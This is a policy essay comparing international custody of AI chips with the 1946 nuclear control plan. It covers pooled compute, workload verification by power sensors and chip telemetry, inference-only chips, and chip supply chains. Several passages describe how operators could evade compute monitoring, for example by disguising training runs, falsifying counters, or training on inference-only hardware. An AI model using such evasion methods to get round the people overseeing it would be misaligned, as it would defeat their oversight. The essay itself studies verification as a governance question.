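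The AI Futures Project stops at regulation because it wants a slowdown and does not think a permanent ban is achievable. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Under Plan A, AI development grows quickly in the early 2030s, pauses in the middle of the decade at roughly the level of human geniuses so that researchers can work on safety, and then resumes with millions of such AIs in use. This timetable requires a great many working chips, and Plan A lets the stock of compute grow while trying to hold back algorithms.

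One participant in an online discussion of the plan suggested the reverse, which was to restrict the supply of chips severely and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this alone might buy 15 to 30 years. The AI Futures Project also sketched a harsher option called Plan S, which one of its members described to readers as a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The group's choice of a middle course therefore looks tentative, and the group could move towards stricter control if governments became willing.

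### Chips pooled by a group of states

The Oxford blueprint proposes that countries other than the United States and China build advanced AI models together. Its 29 authors, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, worry that these countries will otherwise end up relying on foreign AI that its suppliers can withdraw, alter or use to copy their data. A country that refuses such AI avoids the dependence but falls behind economically and militarily.

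Pooling makes sense for training because the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it. Ten countries that each trained their own model would together pay roughly ten times as much as if they trained one jointly. The cost of inference grows with the number of users, so each country could pay for its own. The partnership would have a few core facilities and accept contributions of money, chips, data or staff, much as member states jointly support the physics laboratory CERN.

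Abecassis and colleagues leave open who would own the chips. They cite a Franco-British project in which national computing centres contribute to a shared training run while each keeps full control of its own equipment, so a partnership could work without common property. They are firmer that the partnership, though it might begin by renting, should over time avoid chips located in non-member states or owned by foreign companies, because a provider could cut off access or tamper with the work. Ownership here is meant to secure a supply of computing power, whereas the 1946 board wanted international ownership to deny dangerous plants to everyone else.

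That security would be incomplete. The blueprint acknowledges that "sufficient computing power" currently means chips from American companies, so a country that owned its hardware would still depend on the manufacturer, though not on a company renting out computing power. The quantities are also modest. Five planned European "gigafactories" were each to have at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027, or about half a million in total, while OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The gap is narrower than those figures imply because each newer chip is equivalent to more than one H100, and the blueprint suggests that better methods could make up for some of the rest.

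The partnership would have no authority over anyone else's chips. Its members would promise to develop AI responsibly, which is meant to attract researchers and put pressure on rivals, but a company in California could ignore it. The scheme may be a reasonable answer to dependence on foreign suppliers, but it would do little to prevent a dangerous training run elsewhere and could add another competitor to the race.

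### A single developer

Under MAGIC, member states would remove the consortium's competitors by banning advanced AI development everywhere else. The consortium would work under tight security and share the benefits among its members. Companies could still build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. Like the 1946 board's division between dangerous and safe work, this compromise depends on being able to tell the two kinds of AI apart.

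Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis leave aside whether governments would agree to such a ban and the detailed rules for enforcing it. They describe the consortium, MAGIC, to show where regulation could lead. It matters less whether MAGIC would buy its chips, lease them or borrow them from members than whether anyone else could carry out a large training run in secret. To prevent that, the members would need, in addition to the laboratory itself, most of what the 2025 draft agreement provides for, including declared sites and inspectors.

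Scher and colleagues reject an international laboratory for now. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human values, and that an international organisation would know no better than a company. A monopoly would therefore end the race without solving the technical problem. They leave the idea open for later, since one of the conditions they suggest for lifting their restrictions is a cautious, globally monitored development project.

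### Governments in late 2026

Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after the 1946 plan, and is trying to reach a dozen or so people who might persuade President Trump to sponsor an AI treaty with China. Governments that have made their own proposals have asked for much less.

In September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed a call led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister for stronger controls on advanced AI. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) reports that they want compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting. They also want to explore a new international institution that would set standards, help with verification, and convene governments when AI passes certain capability levels. Such an institution would be close to Belfield's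 agency. Komaitis thinks even that may be too centralised, and would prefer a network of separate expert bodies like the ones that maintain the internet's technical standards and allocate its addresses.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

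None of these guardrails concerns who owns chips, where they are or who may buy them. The promise that people can "step in" implies that somebody has the power to stop a system, but the announcement leaves open whether that is the developer, a national government or an international body. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published the same month, also relies on verification, reporting and independent audit.

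The compact is modest given the danger Burnham describes. He warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If he is right about self-improvement, even the 2025 draft agreement may be too lenient. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They write that once models can automate AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive checks.

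Britain may be asking for what it thinks it can get. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. An agreement without them would leave out most of the world's chips.

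## The same chips serve harmless and dangerous uses

An international body with power over AI chips would have to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. The 1946 board could do this by kind of plant, but a single machine with AI chips may do both kinds of work, answering customers' questions in the morning and training a new model in the afternoon.

### Two uses for uranium, many for chips

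The essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by thedavidsj, treats the mix of harmless and dangerous uses as the main reason chips are unlike uranium. In bulk, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity has many uses, but a government can make sure that uranium goes only to power stations without knowing anything about the people on the grid. AI chips, like electricity, are a general-purpose technology, so anyone who controls how they are used has to look into the affairs of the people who depend on them.

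The separation works for uranium because a power station's customers receive only electricity, from which they cannot recover uranium-235. A data centre also keeps its chips behind a fence, but it sells access to them, and customers decide what the chips compute.

OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025 and a million business customers in November, and both numbers have probably grown since. Epoch AI estimates that the company splits its compute about evenly between inference and research, which would mean about 850,000 H100-equivalents for each at the end of 2025.

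The same chip can switch between harmless and dangerous uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, inserted bursts of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes into ordinary inference on one Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100. Switching a large cluster takes longer because its operators have to load new software and data onto thousands of machines, but they can do it within hours. By contrast, the 1946 board counted on two or three years between a government's decision to misuse denatured fuel and its first few bombs.

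From this, thedavidsj concludes that no known technique can pick out only the excessively risky uses of chips while preserving privacy for nearly everyone else. The author, who reports having advised the US government on chip export controls, spent many months looking for such a technique and decided that probably none exists. The essay still accepts some narrower measures, such as certain export controls and identity checks on customers.

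### What outsiders can tell apart

Several research groups found in 2025 and 2026 that a chip's electricity use reveals a good deal about the work it is doing. Training, unlike inference, calculates how each weight should change and then updates it. The update has a distinctive electrical pattern because the chip spends most of that step moving numbers in and out of memory.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. An inspector would have to enter the building to install such a probe, but would not need to see anyone's weights, prompts or code.

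In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the counters built into Nvidia chips, which report quantities such as temperature and power once a second. They identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of processor, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases, where the operator had disguised the work. They also assume that the operator cannot falsify the counters. If the operator owns the chips, preventing falsification would take additional security hardware.

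A meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be less intrusive still. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated one and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The only disguise that worked against their method required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result in small-scale tests. But other work with a similar rhythm of power use also set off the detector. Ansari had warned in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that power use alone could not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Gargiulo and Kulp's finer probe partly overcomes this limitation for a single chip, but the limitation still applies to a meter on a whole building.

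If "risky" simply means "training", thedavidsj's claim is too strong, because plenty of training is harmless and some inference is dangerous. A clinic that adapts a model to its own paperwork is training, while someone who uses a finished model to break into a bank is running inference.

Kimpson's own method needs no definition of dangerous work, because inspectors record the electrical signature of every permitted kind of work and the monitor raises an alarm at anything else. The monitor caught all 188 of the hidden training episodes that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, users must declare everything in advance. When Kimpson left the reading of prompts, an ordinary part of inference, out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. Harmless non-AI calculations kept the alarm on almost continuously because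 they were also undeclared. These results come from one small model on one chip, and Kimpson did not test how the burden of declaring work grows when a data centre serves thousands of customers.

More precise checks tend to require more disclosure. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how tightly a power reading bounds the amount of computation an operator could hide. Kimpson notes that the bound becomes much tighter once inspectors can re-run the declared work, but this requires access to the operator's code and data, even if only inside a sealed machine.

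These findings weaken the 1946 case for ownership wherever sensors can distinguish permitted from forbidden work. Where sensors cannot, ownership alone does not help, because an owner cannot tell what a tenant runs on a chip just by holding title to it. The owner would have to do all the computing itself or examine its tenants' work.

### Judging what the work is for

Some rules concern the content of the work, such as a ban on deploying a model widely before it passes safety tests. To check such rules, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that operators declare their model weights, training code, and training and usage data. A sealed computer that both sides trust would run the agreed tests on this material and release little more than "pass" or "fail", so inspectors would not read it directly. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a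 version of this with Anthropic, although Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break into the existing hardware. They think the technical methods in general will remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, are more hopeful that purpose-built hardware could prove complex claims about how people use AI without exposing secrets.

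The online draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* challenges thedavidsj most directly. It proposes devices on a data centre's network cables that would turn all traffic into hashes, short codes that identify a piece of data without revealing it. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the original data. The inspectors could then pick random samples for a sealed computer to check, and the computer would disclose only what both sides had agreed to beforehand. In principle this could show that approved models were running and that nobody was using them for forbidden purposes.

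If that worked, it would be nearly the technique that thedavidsj could not find. The proposal is still a working draft, with a request for readers to point out mistakes. It requires evidence of every pass of data through a model, as well as guards, cameras and inspections at each site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the recording stage for a whole cluster, but explicitly does not address which workloads the rules should allow.

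That omitted question is hard to answer even with full access to the content. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police. The company banned the account but decided the threat was not credible or imminent enough to report. Months later the user killed eight people in Canada. A sealed computer would need a written rule for such cases, and OpenAI's employees, who could read everything, did not have one that worked.

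The same essay responds to privacy worries by arguing that Plan A would regulate chip factories and data centres rather than users, much as governments regulate the makers and sellers of addictive medicines. Plan A even calls for consumer AI services to keep no data about their users. This is a good answer for rules about where chips are, how large training runs are, and whether governments can halt them, but not for rules about particular uses. The draft system just described requires operators to store the original data so that inspectors can challenge it later, which is hard to reconcile with keeping no user data.

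### Can a chip be denatured?

A denatured chip, like the reactor fuel the 1946 board hoped for, would do most useful work but be physically unable to do dangerous work. An international owner could leave such chips alone and concentrate on the others, which would keep its monopoly narrow.

The nearest equivalent is a chip that can only run finished models. Companies already sell processors designed for inference, such as Groq's chips and Amazon's Inferentia. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that some of these could be repurposed for training, so designers would have to deliberately make future versions bad at it. Restricting chips to low-precision numbers would not be enough, since developers also use such numbers to train large models.

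An inference-only chip would obstruct the usual way of training a large model, which depends on a backward calculation that inference lacks, but it would not obstruct every way. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes training models by running many slightly altered copies forward, scoring each one, and shifting the weights towards the alterations that scored best. The method ran at up to 91% of the speed of pure inference and worked with whole numbers alone. It did about as well as a standard technique at improving existing models' reasoning. These results show that the label "inference-only" reflects today's usual training methods more than a physical limit. However, the language model the researchers trained from scratch was small, and they used up to a million altered copies, so the results fall well short of showing that inference chips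 could train a leading model.

Such a chip also would not prevent harmful use of an already trained model. People can also use the model's output to train another model on other chips. Low-enriched uranium has a similar weakness, since reactors turn some of it into plutonium.

A second approach is to limit the connections between chips. The thousands of chips that train one model have to exchange updates constantly, and slow links leave them idle. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Five include limits on the speed or delay of connections, while only two would limit the chips' own speed or precision. Slow links are an obstacle today. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run across scattered sites has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model.

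Limited connections would therefore make it harder to combine many small groups of chips into a large one. They would not prevent training inside a group, and the groups could not be very small, because a large model often needs several well-connected chips just to answer a question. Training methods that exchange less data would make the limit even less effective. In the method of Sarkar and colleagues, for example, the machines share only a score for each altered copy of the model.

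Plan A estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could do secretly. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, Plan A would have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, or cap the number of unaltered ones. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. Altered chips would keep people from using consumer devices to get around controls on data centres. They would not affect the chips inside data centres or the devices people already own, and a laptop that cannot train a model might still run a downloaded one.

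*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes a chip that normally runs AI at full speed and slows it down only when necessary. This would be less disruptive than turning off the whole chip, which would also stop any other work on it. But someone has to decide when to slow the AI down, which requires knowing what the chip is doing, whereas denatured fuel was attractive because it needed so little supervision.

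If inference-only chips worked, the world could divide its AI chips into dangerous and safe ones, as the 1946 board divided nuclear plants. An authority that owned only the training chips would still hold about half of the compute at a developer like OpenAI, which is roughly the share of the world's atomic power that the 1946 authority would have had.

### Uranium is partly interchangeable too

Australia sells its uranium only for peaceful use, but an enrichment plant may mix it with uranium from elsewhere, and nobody can then tell which atoms were Australian. Accountants therefore attach Australia's conditions to a proportionate share of the product. Operators can also swap such conditions between equal quantities of equivalent material. Governments have accepted these substitutions for decades, so interchangeability does not by itself rule out international control.

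The substitutions are harmless because a bomb requires a certain amount of material at a certain enrichment, and a swap on paper changes neither. An inspector can still weigh the stock at the end of the year. If an operator replaces an hour of inference with an hour of training, an account kept in chip-hours still balances and the chips are unchanged, but a new model may now exist.

The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but an inspector at an enrichment plant can sample the product and measure how enriched it is. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure how dangerous a file of model weights is. Baker and colleagues call translating policy goals into technical rules an unsolved problem, because neither the FLOP used in training nor a test score fully captures what a model could do.

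### A week on 10,000 chips

Suppose an international owner wants to approve each job before it runs on a cloud company's cluster of 10,000 H100s. The cluster would draw about 10 megawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the cluster can do 1.4 × 10²² FLOP of training in an hour.

| Days | Work | What sensors might establish | What the owner would still have to find out |
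|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Wednesday | A chatbot answers questions and writes code | Inference | Which model it is and what customers want from it |
| Thursday | A drug company simulates molecules | Probably not AI | Which molecules, if weapons are a concern |
| Friday | A hospital group adapts an existing model to its records for six hours, then a bank screens payments | Training, then inference | Which model it is, how much training it has already had, and what the records teach it |
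| Saturday and Sunday | A laboratory trains a new model | Training | Whether this is one stage of a larger run, and what the model will be able to do |

The amount of training is the easiest part to assess. The weekend run uses about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, so under the 2025 draft agreement it would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The hospital's job uses just under 9 × 10²² FLOP, and a seventh hour would take it past the agreement's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. The owner still needs each model's history, because the laboratory may have done an earlier stage of training on somebody else's chips.

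The chatbot poses a different problem, because the company could secretly spend those three days training a model. It would cross the 10²⁴ threshold at which the draft agreement bans training after 69 hours, late on Wednesday evening. The owner therefore needs evidence that the chips were really running inference, and power sensors are most useful for this. They would be less useful on Thursday, because a simulation's power use might rise and fall in a rhythm that looks like training on a meter for the whole building. Baker and colleagues suggest that customers running such simulations could move to ordinary processors, let inspectors analyse their code, or agree on a special checking procedure.

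If the owner relied on signatures of declared work instead, it would need recordings of every job in the table, and the bank could not start on Friday until inspectors had recorded its job. False alarms could also become a burden. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 190,000 a week. This total illustrates how false alarms could add up at scale, but it is not a forecast, because the rate comes from a brief test of one processor and a real system would combine readings from many chips.

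How much the owner has to know depends heavily on the threshold. Baker and colleagues would verify only jobs that use thousands of chips for several months. None of the week's jobs is that large, so inspectors would mainly need to check that weeks like this one did not add up to a hidden project, and the hospital and the bank could keep their data to themselves. A body that held only legal title would need to know even less. If the owner insisted on approving each job for its purpose, it would need to examine the chatbot's conversations and the hospital's records, or have a machine that both sides trusted examine them.

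## Chips are manufactured by private companies, not mined

Uranium ore is fairly common, and highly enriched uranium and plutonium come from industrial plants, as chips do. People often overlook this when they contrast uranium, as a scarce natural resource, with chips, which companies can produce in whatever quantity customers will pay for. Custody depends on how hard the plants are to build, who owns them, and how much money a newcomer can make by building another.

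### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime American bomb programme, tried to corner the supply of uranium before anyone proposed to share it. His staff compiled information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy mineral rights, and in 1945 it secured the whole output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. To avoid questions from Congress, the programme passed tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

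In a secret letter of December 1945, published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945), Groves reported that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of the output of countries then producing uranium. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, makes the broader claim that the Trust held 97% of the world's known uranium. But Groves put the group's share at 60% for large, poorer deposits that companies could soon mine commercially. For deposits that someone might develop in ten years or more if cost didn't matter, it was 35%, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves told his superiors that complete control was impossible.

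He also thought the Soviet Union could not use its own ore unless it completely disregarded cost, and Stalin was willing to do that. In spring 1945 the Soviet secret police, who were using prison labour in the mines, counted only 430 tons of available ore (Mellor 2021, *Soviet uranium boosters*). The Soviet Union then gained substantial deposits in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. By 1948 it had enough ore for an industrial programme, and it tested a bomb in August 1949. Gordin believes the shortage significantly hampered the Soviet project, so the Trust's purchases probably delayed it somewhat.

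The 1946 board's bet on a few rich deposits did not depend on uranium being rare. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes uranium as relatively abundant and predicts many new discoveries. Governments paid well for uranium after the war, and the IAEA now counts 7.9 million tonnes of identified, recoverable resources. Australia has the largest share, with 28% of the resources recoverable for up to $130 per kilogram, according to World Nuclear News' *Invest now to secure long-term uranium future, Red Book says*.

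An enrichment plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste needs about six tonnes of natural uranium to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade material, roughly enough for one bomb. Known uranium resources would therefore be enough for more than a million bombs.

### Enrichment as the lasting bottleneck

Ore alone cannot make a bomb, so governments came to concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing. To prevent proliferation, the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The partner country receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium. Contrary to the article's claim, bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing do have some peaceful uses. France reprocesses fuel from its power stations, and some research reactors use highly enriched uranium. But ordinary power stations need neither,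 so a country that gives them up loses little.

Four organisations hold about 95% of the world's commercial uranium enrichment capacity, and the Russian state company Rosatom alone holds 44%, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank. New plants take years to build. In August 2026 Urenco, a European company, began a large extension to its plant in New Mexico. It expects the first output in 2032 and full capacity in 2036, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026).

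A weapons programme needs only a small enrichment plant, so these figures overstate how hard enrichment is to acquire. The industry measures the effort of separating isotopes in separative work units (SWU). Urenco's extension will supply 2.1 million SWU a year, while the uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000. The extension adds a modest amount to the commercial market, but if its owner reconfigured it, it could enrich enough uranium for roughly 400 bombs a year. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all built enrichment plants without becoming significant commercial suppliers. The smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan ordered centrifuge parts from ordinary engineering companies, including one in Malaysia.

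Leading AI chips are harder to make than centrifuges, and a developer needs far more of them. A country that secretly produced a few thousand a year would have achieved something remarkable, but would still have far fewer than a leading developer uses.

### From design to finished chip

No country can currently make a leading AI chip by itself. Production has five main steps, and a few companies dominate each.

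Engineers design chips by laying out billions of transistors with specialised software, most of it from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in 2023, according to Sastry and colleagues. Its share of all AI compute is lower because Google and Amazon design their own chips.

**Lithography.** A factory prints circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A laser turns droplets of tin into a hot plasma that emits the light, and mirrors direct it onto the wafer. The light source has to be extremely powerful because less than 1% of its energy reaches the wafer, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis of US export controls by the Washington think tank CSIS. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines,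 which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

**Fabrication.** The factory then etches the pattern, adds new material and repeats the process for each layer, which takes months. The industry names each generation of chip technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. In 2020 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all AI chips, had about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation or newer, and Samsung had the rest.

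An AI processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of this memory.

The last step, packaging, joins the processor and its memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC also does much of this work for AI chips.

Sastry and colleagues use this concentration to argue that chips may be easier to control than nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of governments that coordinates nuclear export controls, lists goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses, such as certain vacuum pumps and high-strength steels. Each has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas EUV machines have one. An authority that wanted to track every new EUV machine could start with that company's orders.

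The comparison clearly favours custody of chips, but it covers only today's suppliers. How long they keep their position depends on how quickly a newcomer could match them and whether a factory can operate without their product.

### Kahn and Horowitz on excludability

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Kahn and Horowitz, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that AI has no input that holders can keep from others as easily as plutonium or enriched uranium. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them.

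Compute comes closest, but they think it fails this test. Smugglers already get advanced chips past export controls. The dominance of a few firms is temporary, because the controls give Chinese companies a strong economic reason to develop substitutes, and only partial, because the skill to make slightly less advanced chips is spreading quickly. They think controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up, but cannot keep a technology from them permanently.

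They add that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. Someone cut off from the best chips can therefore still get much of the benefit from worse ones. This seems right, but it makes imperfect controls more useful. A nuclear cartel has failed if it lets through enough material for one bomb. If 5% of the world's AI chips escape control, their holder has 5% of the compute, which may be enough to do something dangerous, but may not.

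Kahn and Horowitz overstate the contrast with uranium when they write that nuclear technology depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". Ore is spread across many countries, and states can be kept from obtaining fissile material mainly because enrichment and reprocessing are difficult. Dominance in enrichment has been temporary too. The United States had 64% of the world's enrichment in 1985, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Panelists talk domestic enrichment expansion at Global 2026*, but has since lost that lead. Nuclear controls survived the change because the main new suppliers joined them.

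The argument is stronger on incentives. Power stations don't need weapons-grade uranium, so hardly any business would profit from producing it. Demand for AI chips is enormous, and each new restriction raises the reward for anyone who can offer an alternative.

### How far China has got

Chinese companies have advanced furthest in chip design. CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, some 1.9 million of them Huawei's and the rest mostly Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market. By July 2026, domestic companies had more than half of China's AI chip market, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). That share is an imperfect measure of quality, because Nvidia's retreat also reflects geopolitics and China's drive for self-reliance, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's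 AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 960, should go on sale in 2027 and will use memory that Huawei developed itself. The company still trails Nvidia's best products, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). One version of the chip will be ready three quarters ahead of schedule, and Huawei plans a new generation every year until 2029, according to Ma's article in a Chinese state newspaper, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026). Ma also reports that the memory company CXMT has begun mass production on a new platform. The chips CXMT announced are a type used mainly in phones and laptops, so they are little evidence of whether it can make the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

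In 2022 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, reached the 7-nanometre generation without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It used older deep ultraviolet machines and split each fine pattern into several coarser ones, which it printed one after another. The extra passes take time and spoil more chips, but they let a factory partly work around a lack of EUV machines, the tightest chokepoint in the supply chain.

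ASML also makes most of the world's advanced DUV machines. In July, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that China had begun to produce its own. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Chinese toolmakers are doing much better in tools for etching and depositing material.

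China is furthest behind in EUV lithography. CSIS had reported that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed to make 5-nanometre chips by 2026, with volume production in 2027. In August 2026, James described a Chinese EUV prototype that had not yet produced any chips. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a light source with an output of 15 watts, whereas ASML's commercial machines use several hundred. A weaker source requires longer exposures, so the machine processes fewer wafers an hour. The source is also only one part of a lithography machine. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the system three to five years from mass production, and *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) is similarly cautious.

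Such forecasts can fail badly. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb in complete secrecy, but it took less than four. Gordin explains that Groves correctly identified the shortages of ore and industry but did not foresee how much Stalin would sacrifice to overcome them. China may also find another route. CSIS points out that IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography in the 1980s because they thought ordinary light was nearing its limits, which ASML later overcame.

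On present evidence, the concentration of chipmaking will probably last until about 2030 and could end soon afterwards, which does not fit well with the 1946 board's requirement that a system hold for a decade or two. But if China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, the world will have two advanced supply chains, which is still very different from being able to make bombs out of clay. Both would consist of huge factories that other governments know about, and China would have to sign any serious agreement anyway. Kahn and Horowitz therefore have a better argument against a Western cartel that denies chips to China than against ownership by a body that includes China. Chinese self-sufficiency would still make such a body harder to create, because a country with its own supply has less to gain by joining.

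### Companies with shareholders and several governments

The American government could offer its nuclear industry to an international authority in 1946 because it owned the industry. Companies had run the wartime plants under contract, but the plants were government property. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made the government the only lawful owner of fissile material in the country. From 1954 companies could own reactors, but they had to lease the fuel.

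For ten years, the United States owned reactor fuel and leased it to private operators, much as an international body might lease out chips. This ended in August 1964, when President Johnson signed the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (U.S. Congress, 1964). In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) said that compulsory government ownership was no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry. The Act left intact the government's power to regulate nuclear material, plants and exports. An international body could not count on keeping control after giving up ownership, because it would have no courts or police of its own to enforce its rules.

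States still own most of the enrichment industry. Rosatom and China's CNNC are state companies, the French state owns most of Orano, and the British and Dutch governments each hold a third of Urenco. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML belong mainly to private investors. Their managers cannot simply hand them over, so a government that wanted to transfer one to an international body would have to buy or seize it, and would owe the shareholders a great deal of money either way.

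Private ownership also affects how many chips will be made in future. TSMC builds factories costing tens of billions of dollars because it expects to sell the chips they make. If an international authority became the only lawful buyer of AI chips, the price it offered would largely determine whether anyone built the next factory. An authority that wanted to slow AI development might welcome this power, but if it also promised cheap computing to poorer countries, it would have to guarantee orders years in advance, as governments did for uranium in the 1950s.

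The companies also answer to different governments. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, South Korea has authority over two of the three main memory makers, and the United States has authority over Nvidia and much of the design software. This division of authority helps enforcement while the governments agree, since a rule-breaker would have to replace several suppliers at once. But any of these governments could hold up an agreement by refusing to take part.

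Taiwan poses a special difficulty because it has the most important chip factories but no seat at the United Nations, and China claims it as its own territory. The IAEA has nonetheless inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades, under an arrangement that also involves the United States. But giving up ownership of its largest company would be a much bigger concession for Taiwan than accepting inspectors at a power station.

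### Factories, designs and future output

An international authority that bought every AI chip in the world at once, but let companies keep making chips and selling them to others, would own 38% of the world's stock a year later and 15% after two years, if the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year and nobody scrapped any chips. The share held by an owner of the world's highly enriched uranium would shrink much more slowly, because the countries with the largest stocks stopped making it for weapons decades ago.

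The 1946 plan covered future production as well as existing stocks. If a chip is like a centrifuge, a chip factory is like a workshop that builds centrifuges, and an authority that owned every centrifuge but none of the workshops would soon lose its monopoly. Each right that the authority added would close off one way around it:

| What the authority controls | What an outsider could still do |
|---|---|
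| Every existing AI chip | Order new ones from TSMC |
| All AI chips from today's factories as well | Build another factory, or convert one that makes phone chips |
| New factories and sales of lithography machines as well | Make chips in China with Chinese machines |
| The Chinese supply chain as well | Design a powerful chip that falls just outside the legal definition of an AI chip |

Chip designers have already exploited such definitions. After the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022, Nvidia produced modified chips, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the limits until Washington tightened them the next year. An authority would therefore need the right to examine new designs and to revise its definition quickly. It probably could not keep the designs secret, because they are files that people can copy, but a stolen design is of little use to anyone without a factory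 that can make the chip.

If the authority owned the factories outright, it would control far more than AI. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all advanced chips in 2022. That share has certainly grown, but TSMC's advanced factories also make the processors for phones and laptops. The authority would be running much of the electronics industry, the kind of sweeping monopoly the 1946 board wanted to avoid.

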